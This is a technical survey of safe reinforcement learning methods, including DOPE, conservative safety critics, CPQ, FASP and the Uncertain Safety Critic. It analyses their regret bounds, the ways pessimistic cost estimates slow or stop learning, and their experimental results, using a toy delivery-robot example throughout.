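The largest q allowed is Δ/(Δ + e), so the baseline runs in a fraction e/(Δ + e) of episodes. This fraction is at most e/Δ, and each of those episodes can lose up to H in reward, so halving the slack Δ can double the loss. The excess e shrinks as 1/√k by episode k, and summing this over K episodes gives about 2√K, which is why the bounds contain a square root. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) finds the same ratio for agents that learn from fixed records, where tightening the constraint by κ reduces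 reward in proportion to κ divided by the slack.

Both algorithms scale up the optimism in the reward to keep the agent exploring despite this dilution. In DOPE, uncertainty about transitions raises the reward estimate H/Δ times as much as it raises the cost estimate.

The delivery robot shows the dilution in its simplest form. The untried ramp has a pessimistic cost of 1, the corridor has a known cost of 0.01, and the budget is 0.05. If the robot takes the ramp with probability q, it needs

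q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.01 ≤ 0.05,

so q can be as high as 0.04/0.99, or about 4%. The robot may try the ramp in one episode out of 25 even while assuming that the ramp always causes a crash. If the corridor's cost were 0.03, the share would fall to 2%, and at 0.05 it would be zero. S-OPS, the algorithm of Stradi and colleagues, applies this rule directly by choosing at random, before each episode, between the baseline and an exploratory policy. A per-action filter with a threshold of 0.05 would block the ramp entirely.

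Because the budget limits only an average, it allows harm from actions already known to be harmful as well as harm from exploration. If the robot learned that the ramp always caused a crash but still earned a reward of 1, the best policy within the budget would keep using the ramp in 4% of episodes. Bura and colleagues warn that a system using their method could enter harmful states a small fraction of the time, which may be unacceptable in a power grid.

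*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) studies a stricter limit on the expected cost of each decision, so a low cost at one step can't offset an excess at another. The algorithm does not need a known safe policy, but it exceeds the limit while it learns. The total excess grows at most in proportion to √K, apart from logarithms and a fixed term.

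### Experiments with DOPE

Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on three small simulated problems and averaged the results over 20 runs. The first was the three-state ring. In the second, a wireless station had to keep a video buffer from running empty while using its fast service for an average of at most five of the ten steps. The third was a week of inventory purchases with a limit on total cost. They compared DOPE with OptPess-LP and with OptCMDP, which is optimistic about the model and has no pessimistic term. AlwaysSafe, a fourth method, could run only on the ring because it needs a description of which features matter for safety.

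OptCMDP violated the constraint in all three problems, while DOPE and OptPess-LP never violated it. DOPE's regret grew linearly while it ran the baseline and then slowed to the square-root growth that the theory predicts. OptPess-LP ran the baseline for long stretches, and in the video and inventory problems its regret had not begun to flatten by the end of the run. Bura and colleagues attribute this to a penalty too large for the reward bonus to overcome. Pessimism also increased DOPE's regret, which was higher than OptCMDP's in the inventory problem.

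The baselines were cautious, with expected costs of only a tenth to a fifth of the budget, which left a lot of slack. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the hardest case in theory, where the baseline almost exhausts the budget. When Bura and colleagues tried less cautious baselines, regret fell slightly, although the regret bound rises as slack shrinks. A less cautious baseline probably earns more reward while it runs, and with this much slack, that seems to have mattered more than the reduction in slack.

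### Tighter bounds

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reduces the factor H³ in DOPE's bound to H^2.5. An episode's total cost lies between 0 and H, so its variance can't exceed order H². But DOPE's penalty allows the remaining cost to vary by as much as H at every step, which adds up to a variance of order H³ over H steps. Yu and colleagues build the H² limit into the penalty, which cuts the regret bound by a factor of √H (ten for 100-step episodes) and the initial baseline phase by a factor of H.

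They also found a minor flaw in DOPE's proof, which relies on each penalty never rising as data accumulate. When the agent sees a next state for the first time, the estimated variance increases, which can raise the penalty. They fixed this by making the penalty depend only on the visit count, but the resulting penalty is larger where transitions are predictable.

The new algorithm, DOPE+, had lower regret than DOPE in a test on a version of the three-state problem, with 30 steps per episode, 200,000 episodes and five runs. Neither algorithm violated the constraint. The test presumably used smaller constants than the proof, because the proof's penalty includes a term of 10,000·H²S² divided by the visit count. Even without its logarithmic factor, that term would still be above 400 per step after 200,000 visits, while the budget for the whole episode is below 30.

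No algorithm can have a regret bound below order H^1.5·√(SAK), even without a safety constraint. DOPE+ matches this limit up to a factor of √S when the slack Δ is a constant fraction of H. When Δ is small, the gap comes mostly from the factor H/Δ.

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) settles how much of the dependence on slack is necessary. It distinguishes the baseline's slack Δ from ρ, the largest slack any policy could achieve. Its algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for a safer policy than the baseline. The algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate of ρ and a pessimistic estimate of the slack of each policy it tests, and it mixes that policy with the baseline so that every episode stays within the budget. When it finds a policy whose slack is certain to be at least half the optimistic estimate of ρ, it stops searching and replaces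 the original baseline with that policy.

As a function of K and the two kinds of slack, the resulting regret is of order

√K/ρ + 1/(Δρ).

For example, suppose the budget is 0.05, the baseline has an expected cost of 0.045, and some other policy costs only 0.01. Then Δ is 0.005 and ρ is 0.04. Over a million episodes, a bound of √K/Δ is 200,000, while the new bound is 25,000 + 5,000 = 30,000, both ignoring constants and logarithms. A poor baseline slows the agent at first but need not do so permanently.

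Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that is safe in every episode can improve on this formula by more than logarithmic factors. For the second term, they consider two possible worlds between which a safe action and an unsafe one are swapped. Until the agent can tell the worlds apart, its policy must be safe in both, so it can give these actions a combined probability of only about Δ/ρ. Each trial of one of these actions provides information of order ρ², or about Δρ per episode, so the agent needs about 1/(Δρ) episodes to tell which world it is in.

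Much of the increase in episodes needed when slack is small comes from requiring exact compliance. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, count the episodes an agent needs to find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best, when the agent may exceed the budget during learning. If the final policy may also exceed the budget by ε, the agent needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, the same as with no safety constraint. If the final policy must comply exactly, the agent needs on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) episodes, where ρ is the largest possible slack. This is (H/ρ)² times as many, or a hundred times as many when ρ is one tenth of H. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) had already proved a lower bound with the same 1/ρ² factor for agents that can sample any state-action pair.

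### How many trips certify the ramp

The delivery robot can use the ramp in every episode once its upper bound on the ramp's crash probability is below 5%. The number of trips this takes depends heavily on the type of bound. After n crash-free trips, the exact binomial bound at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which falls below 5% after only 59 trips.

After n crash-free trips, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of √(ln(1/0.05) / (2n)) on the crash probability, which falls below 0.05 only when n reaches 600. The inequality must hold for the most variable outcomes possible, such as a ramp that causes a crash half the time, so it doesn't use the fact that rare crashes produce little variation. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which DOPE uses for transition probabilities, accounts for the observed variation and needs 174 trips.

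DOPE uses a Hoeffding bonus for costs that must hold for every state-action pair in every episode. With the robot's two routes, 100,000 episodes and 95% overall confidence, that bonus alone stays above 0.05 until the robot has made about 14,900 crash-free trips.

If the robot takes the ramp in a fixed 4% of episodes, it needs about 1,460 episodes to make 59 ramp trips. If it instead recalculates the exact bound after every trip, it can use the ramp more often as crash-free trips accumulate. After ten such trips the bound is 26% and the robot can take the ramp in 16% of episodes, rising to 47% after 30 trips. The 59 trips then take about 254 episodes on average. This figure is somewhat too low, because a 95% bound is valid for a single calculation and the robot makes dozens. DOPE includes K in its logarithms to account for such repeated use.

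The calculation also assumes that no crash occurs. The ramp's true crash rate is 1%, so the chance of at least one crash in 59 trips is 45%. One crash raises the number of trips the exact bound requires from 59 to 93.

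## Conservative safety critics

Visit counts are of little use to an agent that observes camera images or joint angles, because it almost never meets the same state twice and nearly every count is 0. Such agents rely on neural networks, which return an estimate for any action whether or not the data support it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues made these estimates pessimistic with a conservative safety critic, a single cost critic trained with an extra term in its loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The extra term raises the critic's cost predictions for actions that are rare or absent in the data.

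### The training loss

The extra term comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed for reward estimates. CQL is for agents that learn from a fixed dataset and so can't discover, by trying an action, that they have overrated it. It lowers the reward estimates of actions the policy would take and raises those of actions in the data. For costs, Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse both signs. Their loss is

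α·(E_data[Q_C(s,a)] − E_π[Q_C(s,a)]) + ½·E_data[(Q_C(s,a) − y)²].

E_data averages over recorded state-action pairs, and E_π averages over recorded states with actions drawn from the current policy. Minimising the first part of the loss pushes estimates down for recorded actions and up for the policy's actions, with a strength set by α. The second part fits the observed costs. Its target y is the recorded cost plus γ times the critic's own estimate for the next state and the policy's next action. With α = 0, the critic is an ordinary cost critic.

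*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a version for costs that does not depend on the policy. It pushes up the cost estimates of all actions in a state in proportion to exp(−Q_C), so it pushes hardest on the lowest estimates. If two actions have estimates of 0 and 1, the first receives 73% of the push. This targets the actions that look safest, where an underestimate does the most damage. However, the published formula has a minus sign in front of its logarithm, which would lower these estimates, contrary to the paper's explanation.

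### How far each estimate moves

In a finite table, where every estimate can move independently, the loss has an exact solution. Let π be the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and β the share of the records for s that contain a. The part of the loss that depends on Q_C(s,a) is then proportional to

α(β − π)Q_C + ½β(Q_C − T)²,

where T is the average target for the pair. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so α(β − π) + β(Q_C − T) = 0, which gives

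Q_C(s,a) = T + α(π/β − 1).

For example, suppose 90% of the delivery robot's recorded trips used the corridor and 10% used the ramp. The policy now picks each route half the time, and α is 0.1. The ramp's estimate rises by 0.1 × (0.5/0.1 − 1) = 0.4, and the corridor's falls by 0.044. If the best guess for each route is a 1% chance of a crash, the critic predicts 41% for the ramp and −3.4% for the corridor.

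The critic gives an upper bound for the policy's average but not for every action, since the corridor's estimate is too low. The average rises by 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.044 = 0.178. Kumar and colleagues prove that this shift is never in the wrong direction. The shift equals α times the sum of (π − β)²/β over the actions. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies that sum as the Pearson chi-squared divergence between the policy and the data, which is zero only when the two match.

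Kumar and colleagues first analyse a simpler loss that leaves out the push on recorded actions. In its cost version, this loss adds α·π/β, which is never negative, to each estimate. In the example, the estimate for the ramp rises by 0.5 and the one for the corridor by 0.056. If α is large enough to cover sampling error, every estimate for a recorded pair is an upper bound. The full loss includes the push on recorded actions, which makes the average bound tighter but gives up the bound for each pair. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the full loss rather than the simpler one, even though they also use the critic to accept or reject single actions.

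The lowering can make an action look safe even when the records show it is dangerous. Suppose the ramp causes a crash 40% of the time and makes up 10% of the records, and the policy has learned to take it only 1% of the time. With α = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, a critic that stores its estimates in a table would give the ramp 0.4 + 0.5 × (0.01/0.1 − 1) = −0.05. It would rate the ramp as safer than a route that never causes a crash. The estimate would rise if the policy began to favour the ramp again, but until then a per-action filter would allow it.

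### Mismatch instead of scarcity

The shift depends on proportions, not the amount of data. Nine corridor trips and one ramp trip produce the same shift as nine million and one million. If α and the mismatch stay fixed, more data does not shrink the excess, although a pessimistic estimate should tighten as data accumulate. Kumar and colleagues show that the α needed for a valid bound falls with more data, so a designer could lower it over time.

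The opposite error occurs when the data are few but match the policy. If the robot has made one crash-free trip on each route and its policy picks each half the time, both shifts are zero and both estimates are 0. Yet after one crash-free trip, the 95% upper confidence bound on the ramp's crash probability is still 95%. The α required for a valid bound is proportional to the sampling error divided by the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the data, so it grows without limit as the policy approaches the data.

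What the loss does provide is a brake on changes in behaviour. In the 90/10 example, with a best guess of 1% for both routes and a budget of 0.05, a policy that takes the ramp with probability q has an average estimated cost of

0.01 + 0.1 × (q − 0.1)² / 0.09.

This stays within the budget up to q = 0.29, so the robot could raise its use of the ramp from 10% to 29%. The new trips would raise the ramp's share of the records, which would allow a further increase.

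A safe action that appears seldom in the data also receives a high cost estimate, merely because it is rare. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports a related problem for rewards. On two simulated robot tasks, CQL performed worse as the share of random behaviour rose in datasets that mixed it with expert behaviour.

### Actions wholly absent from the data

For an untried action, β is 0 and the formula divides by zero. The only part of the loss that still involves the action is −α·π·Q_C, which keeps falling as the estimate rises, so the loss has no finite minimum. Kumar and colleagues assume that every action has nonzero probability in the data, so their bounds do not cover untried actions.

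In practice, the estimate for an untried action depends on how long training lasts, how the network links different actions and what range its output can take. Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap Q_C at 1. An estimate at the cap is a valid upper bound for any action, but an untried action's estimate may take a long time to reach it. Suppose a table of estimates starts at 0 and plain gradient descent updates it with α = 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.0002, the values from the experiments. If the policy proposes the ramp half the time, the ramp's estimate rises by 0.00005 per update and reaches 1 after 20,000 updates.

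Fitting a neural network to the corridor's low costs also lowers its estimate for a ramp that looks similar. In the idealised wide network that Ghasemipour and colleagues analysed, a link of 0.8 between the two routes would make the ramp's estimate rise at 36% of its speed in a table, so the estimate would need about 56,000 updates.

Some evidence suggests that the loss has the intended effect in real networks, although this evidence concerns rewards. Kumar and colleagues trained CQL on two datasets from a simulated hopping robot and compared reward estimates for random and recorded actions. With CQL, even the best random action generally had a lower estimate than the recorded actions. With a method that kept the policy close to the data but did not change the loss for reward estimates, the best random action generally had a higher estimate than the recorded ones. For a cost critic, the corresponding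 result would be higher estimates for random actions than for recorded ones.

### Filtering the policy's proposals

Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the critic both to train the policy and to filter its actions. During training, the policy maximises reward with the usual tuned penalty λ on estimated cost. Each update may change the policy only slightly, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies. When acting, the agent draws an action from the policy and carries it out if Q_C is at or below a threshold. Otherwise, it draws again. After 100 unsuccessful draws, it takes the action with the lowest Q_C.

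Because of this fallback, the filter can't guarantee safety in a state where every proposal looks dangerous. It can also miss a rare safe option. If 1% of the policy's proposals would pass, 100 draws find one only 63% of the time. But without a limit on the number of draws, an overcautious critic could leave the agent drawing forever.

The threshold is

(1 − γ)(d − F),

where d is the budget and F is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of data collection. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 0.05 and no recent failures, the threshold is 0.0005. The ramp in the table example, rising by 0.00005 per update, would reach it after only ten updates.

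This threshold is far stricter than the budget. Q_C already covers failures in the rest of the episode, so with an accurate critic the agent would reject even the corridor, whose 1% crash risk is within the 5% budget. If 10% of recent episodes ended in failure, the threshold would be −0.0005, and no estimate of zero or more could pass. The agent would then always take the action with the lowest estimate among those it drew. This is cautious if the critic ranks actions correctly, but it also favors actions whose risk the critic underestimates. The algorithm sets F equal to the budget in the first round, so the threshold starts at 0.

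### What the theorems assume

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove three results about the method. The first limits the failure probability after each policy update. With high probability it is at most

d + z − x/(1 − γ) + 2γ√(2m)/(1 − γ)².

z is the sampling error in the measured failure rate. The next term contains x, the average amount by which the critic overstates the extra cost of the policy's actions compared with the previous policy. The last term accounts for the change in the policy, where m is the limit on the KL divergence per update. Its factor of 2 is a worst-case value, because the algorithm can't calculate the exact value before the update.

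The experiments used γ = 0.99 and m = 0.01, which make the last term 2,800. A bound on a probability is informative only if it is below 1. To cancel the last term, x would have to exceed 28, but if all estimates lie between 0 and 1, x is at most 2 and would remove at most 200. Reducing the last term to 1 by changing m alone would require m to be about 0.0000000013, nearly eight million times smaller than the value used. The theorem therefore gives no useful limit on failures in the experiments.

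The small policy updates also weaken the pessimism. For small changes, the chi-squared divergence is about twice the KL divergence. If all the data came from the previous policy, a KL limit of 0.01 would keep the chi-squared divergence to about 0.02, and with α = 0.5 the average shift in one critic update would be only about 0.01. But the data also include actions from older policies, which may differ more from the current one.

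The proof assumes that every action the agent takes has passed the filter, which is false whenever the agent falls back on the action with the lowest estimated cost. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the guarantee early in training, while the critic is still inaccurate.

Their second theorem concerns how quickly the policy approaches the best reward. After T updates, the shortfall is at most

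log A/(ηT) + 1/((1 − γ)²T) + K·(λ₁ + … + λ_T)/(ηT),

where A is the number of actions, η is the policy's learning rate and λ₁ to λ_T are the successive weights on cost. The first two terms shrink toward zero as T grows. The last comes from the safety constraint, and its factor K can be as large as 5,600 at the experimental settings. Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that it shrinks too, because λ falls at every update and the sum of the weights therefore stays bounded. But λ has to rise when the policy exceeds its budget. Even a λ that always falls can settle at a positive value, as it should when the constraint limits the best policy, and then the last term does not shrink to zero.

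In the third theorem, the budget shrinks in proportion to 1/√t during training. The total number of failures then grows at most in proportion to √(SAT), where T is now the number of recorded steps and S the number of states, so failures become rarer over time. The proof drops the term for policy change. This is valid only if x is large enough to cancel that term, which at the experimental settings again requires an x above 28.

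### Experiments on simulated robots

The experiments support the method better than the theorems do. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks, with four random seeds and episodes of 500 steps. In two tasks, a point or a car had to reach a goal without spending too long in traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it or moving it out of a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. This was so difficult that every method started from a controller already trained to keep the robot standing.

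The comparison included a learner with no safety constraint, the same learner with 10 subtracted from its reward for each failure, constrained policy optimisation (an established method), and an ensemble of 20 safety critics. The conservative critic reduced failure rates by up to 50% relative to earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better reward. Constrained policy optimisation and the ensemble also eventually reached nearly zero failures, but much later in training than the conservative critic.

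Stricter budgets led to fewer failures but slower gains in reward. Even with a budget of 0, the agent failed quite a few times early on. Average failures fell below the budget after about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute the early failures mainly to errors in the newly trained network. The table formula suggests another reason. In the first episodes the records come from the current policy, so the upward and downward pushes nearly cancel, and little raises the critic's estimates of danger before the first failure.

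On the car task, the researchers added outside data consisting of 1,000 recorded steps, each labelled safe or unsafe according to whether the car was in a trap. All the methods then failed less often, and the conservative critic improved the most.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the conservative loss. Performance was nearly the same with α set to 0.05, 0.5 and 5, although the table formula predicts shifts a hundred times larger at 5 than at 0.05. This may be because the threshold is so low that the agent often has to fall back on the action with the lowest estimate, which makes the ranking of actions matter more than the size of the estimates. The published comparisons do not include a run with α = 0, which would have separated the effect of the loss from the effects of the filter and the small policy updates. The closest substitute is the ensemble method, which also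 has safety critics but differs in more than the loss.

### When no later trial can correct the estimate

An online agent that rates a safe action as dangerous may still get to try it, but an agent that learns offline, from a fixed dataset, cannot. Pessimism is still more common in offline learning because optimistic errors also go uncorrected until the policy is in use.

*Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) addresses a weakness in the obvious approach of training a cost critic and keeping the policy close to the data. If half the data come from a reckless policy, staying close to them means copying reckless actions. Removing the unsafe records would also remove many of the high rewards. The paper's method, CPQ, is meant to combine the good parts of the safe and unsafe records while avoiding actions that the data do not support.

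CPQ first trains a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each recorded action into a short random code and reconstructs the action from it. Training keeps these codes close to a standard normal distribution. When the policy proposes an action whose code is too far from that distribution, CPQ labels it out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the data for that state. The cost critic's loss then raises the cost estimates of labelled actions only. Xu and colleagues chose not to reverse CQL directly because that would also raise the estimated cost of familiar actions whenever the policy proposed them.

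The algorithm increases the upward push until the average estimated cost of the labelled actions reaches 1.5 times the budget. If a robot learns only from corridor trips and has a budget of 0.05, the ramp's target would be 0.075. An estimate at that level marks the ramp as unsafe because it exceeds the budget, but it is not an upper bound on the ramp's crash probability.

When an action's estimated cost exceeds the budget, CPQ treats its future reward as 0, both when training the reward critic and when improving the policy. Xu and colleagues found that the usual penalty λ worked poorly because raising the cost estimates of untried actions also affected the estimates for nearby familiar actions. Zero is pessimistic in their setting because rewards are never negative. If every action had a negative reward, a value of zero would make the over-budget actions attractive.

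The paper proves that a large enough push raises the estimated cost of every labelled action above the budget. Like the CQL proofs, this proof divides by the action's probability in the data and assumes that probability is above zero. The result therefore covers rare actions but not actions that never appear in the data, which are the ones the label is meant for.

The experiments used three simulated walking and running robots that had to limit the torque on their joints. Each dataset contained two million steps, half from a safe policy with low reward and half from an unsafe policy with high reward. CPQ earned more reward than the other offline methods while staying within the limit. Its cost was sometimes well below the limit because the autoencoder mistook some familiar actions for unfamiliar ones, which raised their estimated costs. The algorithm cannot correct such a mistake, so if the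 ramp is as safe as the corridor, the robot will keep avoiding it until somebody collects new data and retrains it.

### Later offline methods

Two research groups tested CPQ against newer methods in 2025, on tasks from the same benchmark. Both scaled the costs so that a policy with a cost below 1 is within the limit. Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, found that CPQ exceeded the limit on four of nine tasks and earned an average reward of only 0.16, on a scale where about 1 is the best in the data. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, found it within the limit on three of four tasks but often too cautious. On the tasks that both groups used, their results for CPQ partly contradict each other:

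| Simulated robot | Tao and colleagues: reward, cost | Guo and colleagues: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −1.02, 0.90 | −1.01, 0.00 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.29, 0.71 | 0.71, 14.7 |
| Hopper | 0.39, 15.31 | 0.57, 0.00 |

The half-cheetah policy was safe in one study and far over the limit in the other, and the reverse was true for the hopper. The groups may have used different cost limits, settings or random seeds. Whatever the reason, labeling unfamiliar actions as unsafe did not reliably produce a safe policy, and the resulting policy sometimes earned very little reward.

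Guo and colleagues also raise the estimated cost of the policy's actions, but they add a second safeguard. They train a diffusion model, a type of network that learns to generate realistic samples, on the actions in the data, and penalise the policy for moving away from those actions. Their method stayed within the limit on all four tasks, with rewards between 0.68 and 0.88. They prove that the cost of a policy close to the data can't be much higher than that of the policy that collected them. This offers no protection if the data come from an unsafe policy. The bound on the increase also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, a KL divergence of 0.01 and costs of at most 1 per step, it allows an increase of at least 1,414, although the total discounted cost can never exceed 100.

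Tao and colleagues extend CPQ's treatment of unfamiliar actions to unfamiliar states and to familiar actions that lead to danger later. Their method, FASP, gives each recorded state-action pair a score equal to the largest discounted cost in the steps that follow. With a discount of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, it labels a pair as unsafe if a cost of 1 follows within about 14 steps. An autoencoder then generates more unsafe pairs, along with pairs unlike those in the data. FASP raises the cost estimates of all these pairs and lowers their reward estimates.

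FASP stayed within the cost limit on all nine tasks, with an average cost of 0.08 and an average reward of 0.72, while CPQ had an average cost of 2.70 and an average reward of 0.16. The experiments did not include FASP without the generated pairs, so they don't show how much those pairs contributed. They did include different thresholds for the danger score. On a task in which the ant robot runs under a speed limit, a threshold of 0.95, which flags only immediate danger, gave a reward of 1.21 and a cost of 2.66, well over the cost limit. A threshold of 0.5 gave a reward of 0.83 and a cost of 0.07. At 0.1, which flags even distant dangers, both were 0.

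## How pessimism slows or stops learning

An agent that can interact with its environment may be no better at correcting an exaggerated cost estimate than one that learns from a fixed dataset, because it avoids actions with high cost estimates and so never collects the data that would lower those estimates. Pessimism can also distort the slopes of the cost estimates, which a policy follows when it adjusts its actions.

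### The self-confirming loop

Suppose the delivery robot uses a per-action filter with a threshold of 0.05 and starts with a cost estimate of 1 for the untried ramp. The filter blocks the ramp, so the robot takes the corridor. The trip adds a record for the corridor but none for the ramp, so the ramp's estimate stays at 1 and the filter blocks it again in the next episode. After a million episodes, the robot has estimated the corridor's crash rate to within about 0.02 percentage points but still has no data on the ramp.

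The ramp is in fact as safe as the corridor and gives twice the reward. The robot misses out on 0.5 reward per episode, or 50,000 over 100,000 episodes, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Under algorithms such as DOPE, regret grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, because the slack in the budget lets the agent try uncertain actions in some episodes.

An agent with a tuned penalty and no filter would also escape the loop. When the weight λ on cost is 1, the corridor's adjusted reward is 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.49 and the ramp's is 1 − 1 = 0. But λ falls while the policy's cost is below the budget, and the ramp becomes the better choice once λ is below about 0.505. If λ falls by 0.01 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.0004 per episode, this takes about 1,240 episodes. The robot would then start using the ramp without any evidence that it was safe.

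Gao and colleagues point out that when an action's cost is overestimated, the error spreads little to other estimates because the policy tends to avoid that action. This avoidance also leaves the original error uncorrected.

### Why only some errors get corrected

When a cost estimate is too low, the robot tries the action and gets the data that corrects the estimate. If the ramp caused a crash 40% of the time and its estimate were 0, the robot would take the ramp and have its first crash after 2.5 trips on average. If the estimate is too high, the robot avoids the ramp and gets no data that could correct it.

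This asymmetry can also trap an agent that is not pessimistic. Suppose the ramp's true crash rate is 1%, and the filter estimates it with the plain average of past crashes, starting at 0. A crash on any of the first 19 trips lifts the average above 5%, and the filter then blocks the ramp permanently. The chance of this is 1 − 0.99^19, or 17%, so about one robot in six would abandon a safe route because of early bad luck, compared with every robot if the starting value were pessimistic.

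In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) called this pattern the hot stove effect and used it to explain why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

A learner can develop this bias without avoiding an option completely, as Denrell (2024) shows with a small example in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. A learner twice samples an option whose payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then samples ten more times if the first two payoffs average above zero, and only once more otherwise. The learner's final estimate averages −0.141, and 59% of learners underrate the option. The first two payoffs make up two thirds of the evidence after a bad start but only a sixth after a good one. Denrell proves that the average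 is biased for any payoff distribution if a better first impression always leads to more samples. The bias fades as samples accumulate. The direction reverses for costs, so an agent that merely takes a costly-looking action less often will tend to overestimate its cost for a while.

Theoretical work on reward learning reaches a similar conclusion about pessimism. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) studies bandits, which are decision problems with a single state, and proves that regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds when agents rely on confidence intervals of a fixed, narrow width. It concludes that pessimism under uncertainty is not a productive way to explore. Rashid and colleagues prove the same kind of growth for a version of their algorithm that omits its bonus when choosing actions. In safe-exploration experiments, Wendl and colleagues found that their agent failed to expand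 the region it knew to be safe when it had too little optimism about reward.

### Agents that stop short of the goal

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that overlooked a safe route. The agent had to cross a grid by one of two paths. The short path usually cost 2, but 20 when a guard was present. The long path always cost 4. The agent had to keep its average cost over the worst 5% of episodes below 5, so only the long path was acceptable.

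With a 15% chance of a guard, an established risk-averse algorithm learned to take the long path in six of ten runs. With a 10% chance, it did so in only three. It could get stuck and take neither path, which the paper attributes to overestimating the long path's cost. When the agent explored using a lower bound on cost and an upper bound on reward, it learned to take the long path in ten and eight runs, respectively. This supports the paper's explanation, but the experiment changed the reward estimates as well as the cost estimates. This optimistic agent has no guarantee of safety while it learns.

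*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure on a small simulated island. The agent had to reach a goal without stepping into the water, which ended the episode with a penalty. After some early failures, it gave low values to all states, even those far from water. It then moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the 100-step limit. When the researchers gave the agent each cell's distance from the water, it assigned low values mainly to cells at the water's edge and learned the best route. The penalty was part of the reward, so the experiment did not test a cost critic, but the agent's avoidance preserved its errors in the same way.

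Outside such a toy problem, nobody can give the agent its distance to danger, so Mani and colleagues trained a network to predict, from the agent's own records, how many steps separate a state from the next cost. Adding this prediction to the policy's inputs raised the success rate of constrained policy optimisation in a simulated driving task from 9% to 47% and cut the total cost during training from 2,715 to 1,997, averaged over five runs. Results varied widely between runs, but they suggest that some excessive caution arises because the agent cannot tell dangerous states from safe ones. In two navigation tasks, the researchers also found that the conservative safety critic kept to the cost limit better than another method but performed the task less well.

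### Flat and misleading gradients

When actions are continuous, such as a speed or a steering angle, training adjusts each action in the direction that most improves estimated reward minus λ times estimated cost, instead of having the policy compare a list of options. This direction depends on the gradients of the two estimates, meaning how steeply they rise or fall as the action changes. The cost gradient changes if a critic adds more to some actions' cost estimates than to others, but not if it adds the same amount to all of them. Even a uniform increase may cause a filter to start blocking actions.

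Suppose the robot chooses its speed v in metres per second, earns a reward of 0.5v and has a true crash probability of 0.01v². Its budget of 0.05 allows speeds up to 2.24. Most of its records are from trips at a speed of 1, and a conservative critic adds 0.2(v − 1)² to the cost of unfamiliar speeds. At a speed of 1.5, the true cost rises by 0.03 per unit of speed, but the critic's estimate rises by 0.23. With λ at 3, the correct gradient is 0.5 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.41, which would speed the robot up, but the critic's gradient is 0.5 − 3 × 0.23 = −0.19, which slows it down. If λ and the critic stay fixed, the robot settles at a speed of about 1.35.

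If a critic is so pessimistic that it estimates the maximum cost of 1 at every speed, the cost gradient is zero, and multiplying it by a larger λ has no effect. The policy then follows only the reward gradient and speeds up. This leaves safety to the filter, which cannot rank the actions either.

In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue that conservative safety critics often cause such problems because they blur the line between dangerous and merely unfamiliar actions, and because their exaggerated costs in safe regions drown out the reward signal. The paper's alternative, the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), is meant to raise cost estimates mainly where the critic is uncertain or the predicted cost is high.

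### How the Uncertain Safety Critic works

USC first assigns an uncertainty score to each recorded state-action pair in the current training batch:

u(s,a) = g · (Σ gᵢᵀgᵢ + δI)⁻¹ · gᵀ.

Here g lists how much the critic's output for the pair changes when each of the network's weights changes slightly. The sum runs over the pairs in the batch, I is the identity matrix, and δ is a tiny number that keeps the matrix invertible. The score u is high when the rest of the batch does little to determine the critic's output for that pair. In a table, where each pair has its own entry, u is about 1/n for a pair that occurs n times in the batch.

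The weight on the pessimistic part of the loss is

w = log(1 + u),

doubled if the pair's predicted cost is above the batch average. For each recorded pair, the loss is then

½(Q_C(s,a) − y)² + ½w·[log Σ exp(q(s,a′)) − q(s,a)].

The first part fits the critic to its usual target y. In the second part, q is the cost estimate after subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The sum runs over actions a′ drawn at random from the whole range, independently of the policy, so it can include untried actions that the policy would rarely propose.

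Bethell and colleagues say that the second part of the loss raises the estimates of these alternative actions. As printed, it would do the opposite, because minimising the loss would lower those estimates and raise that of the recorded action. The extended abstract has the same signs, so this may be a misprint carried over between versions.

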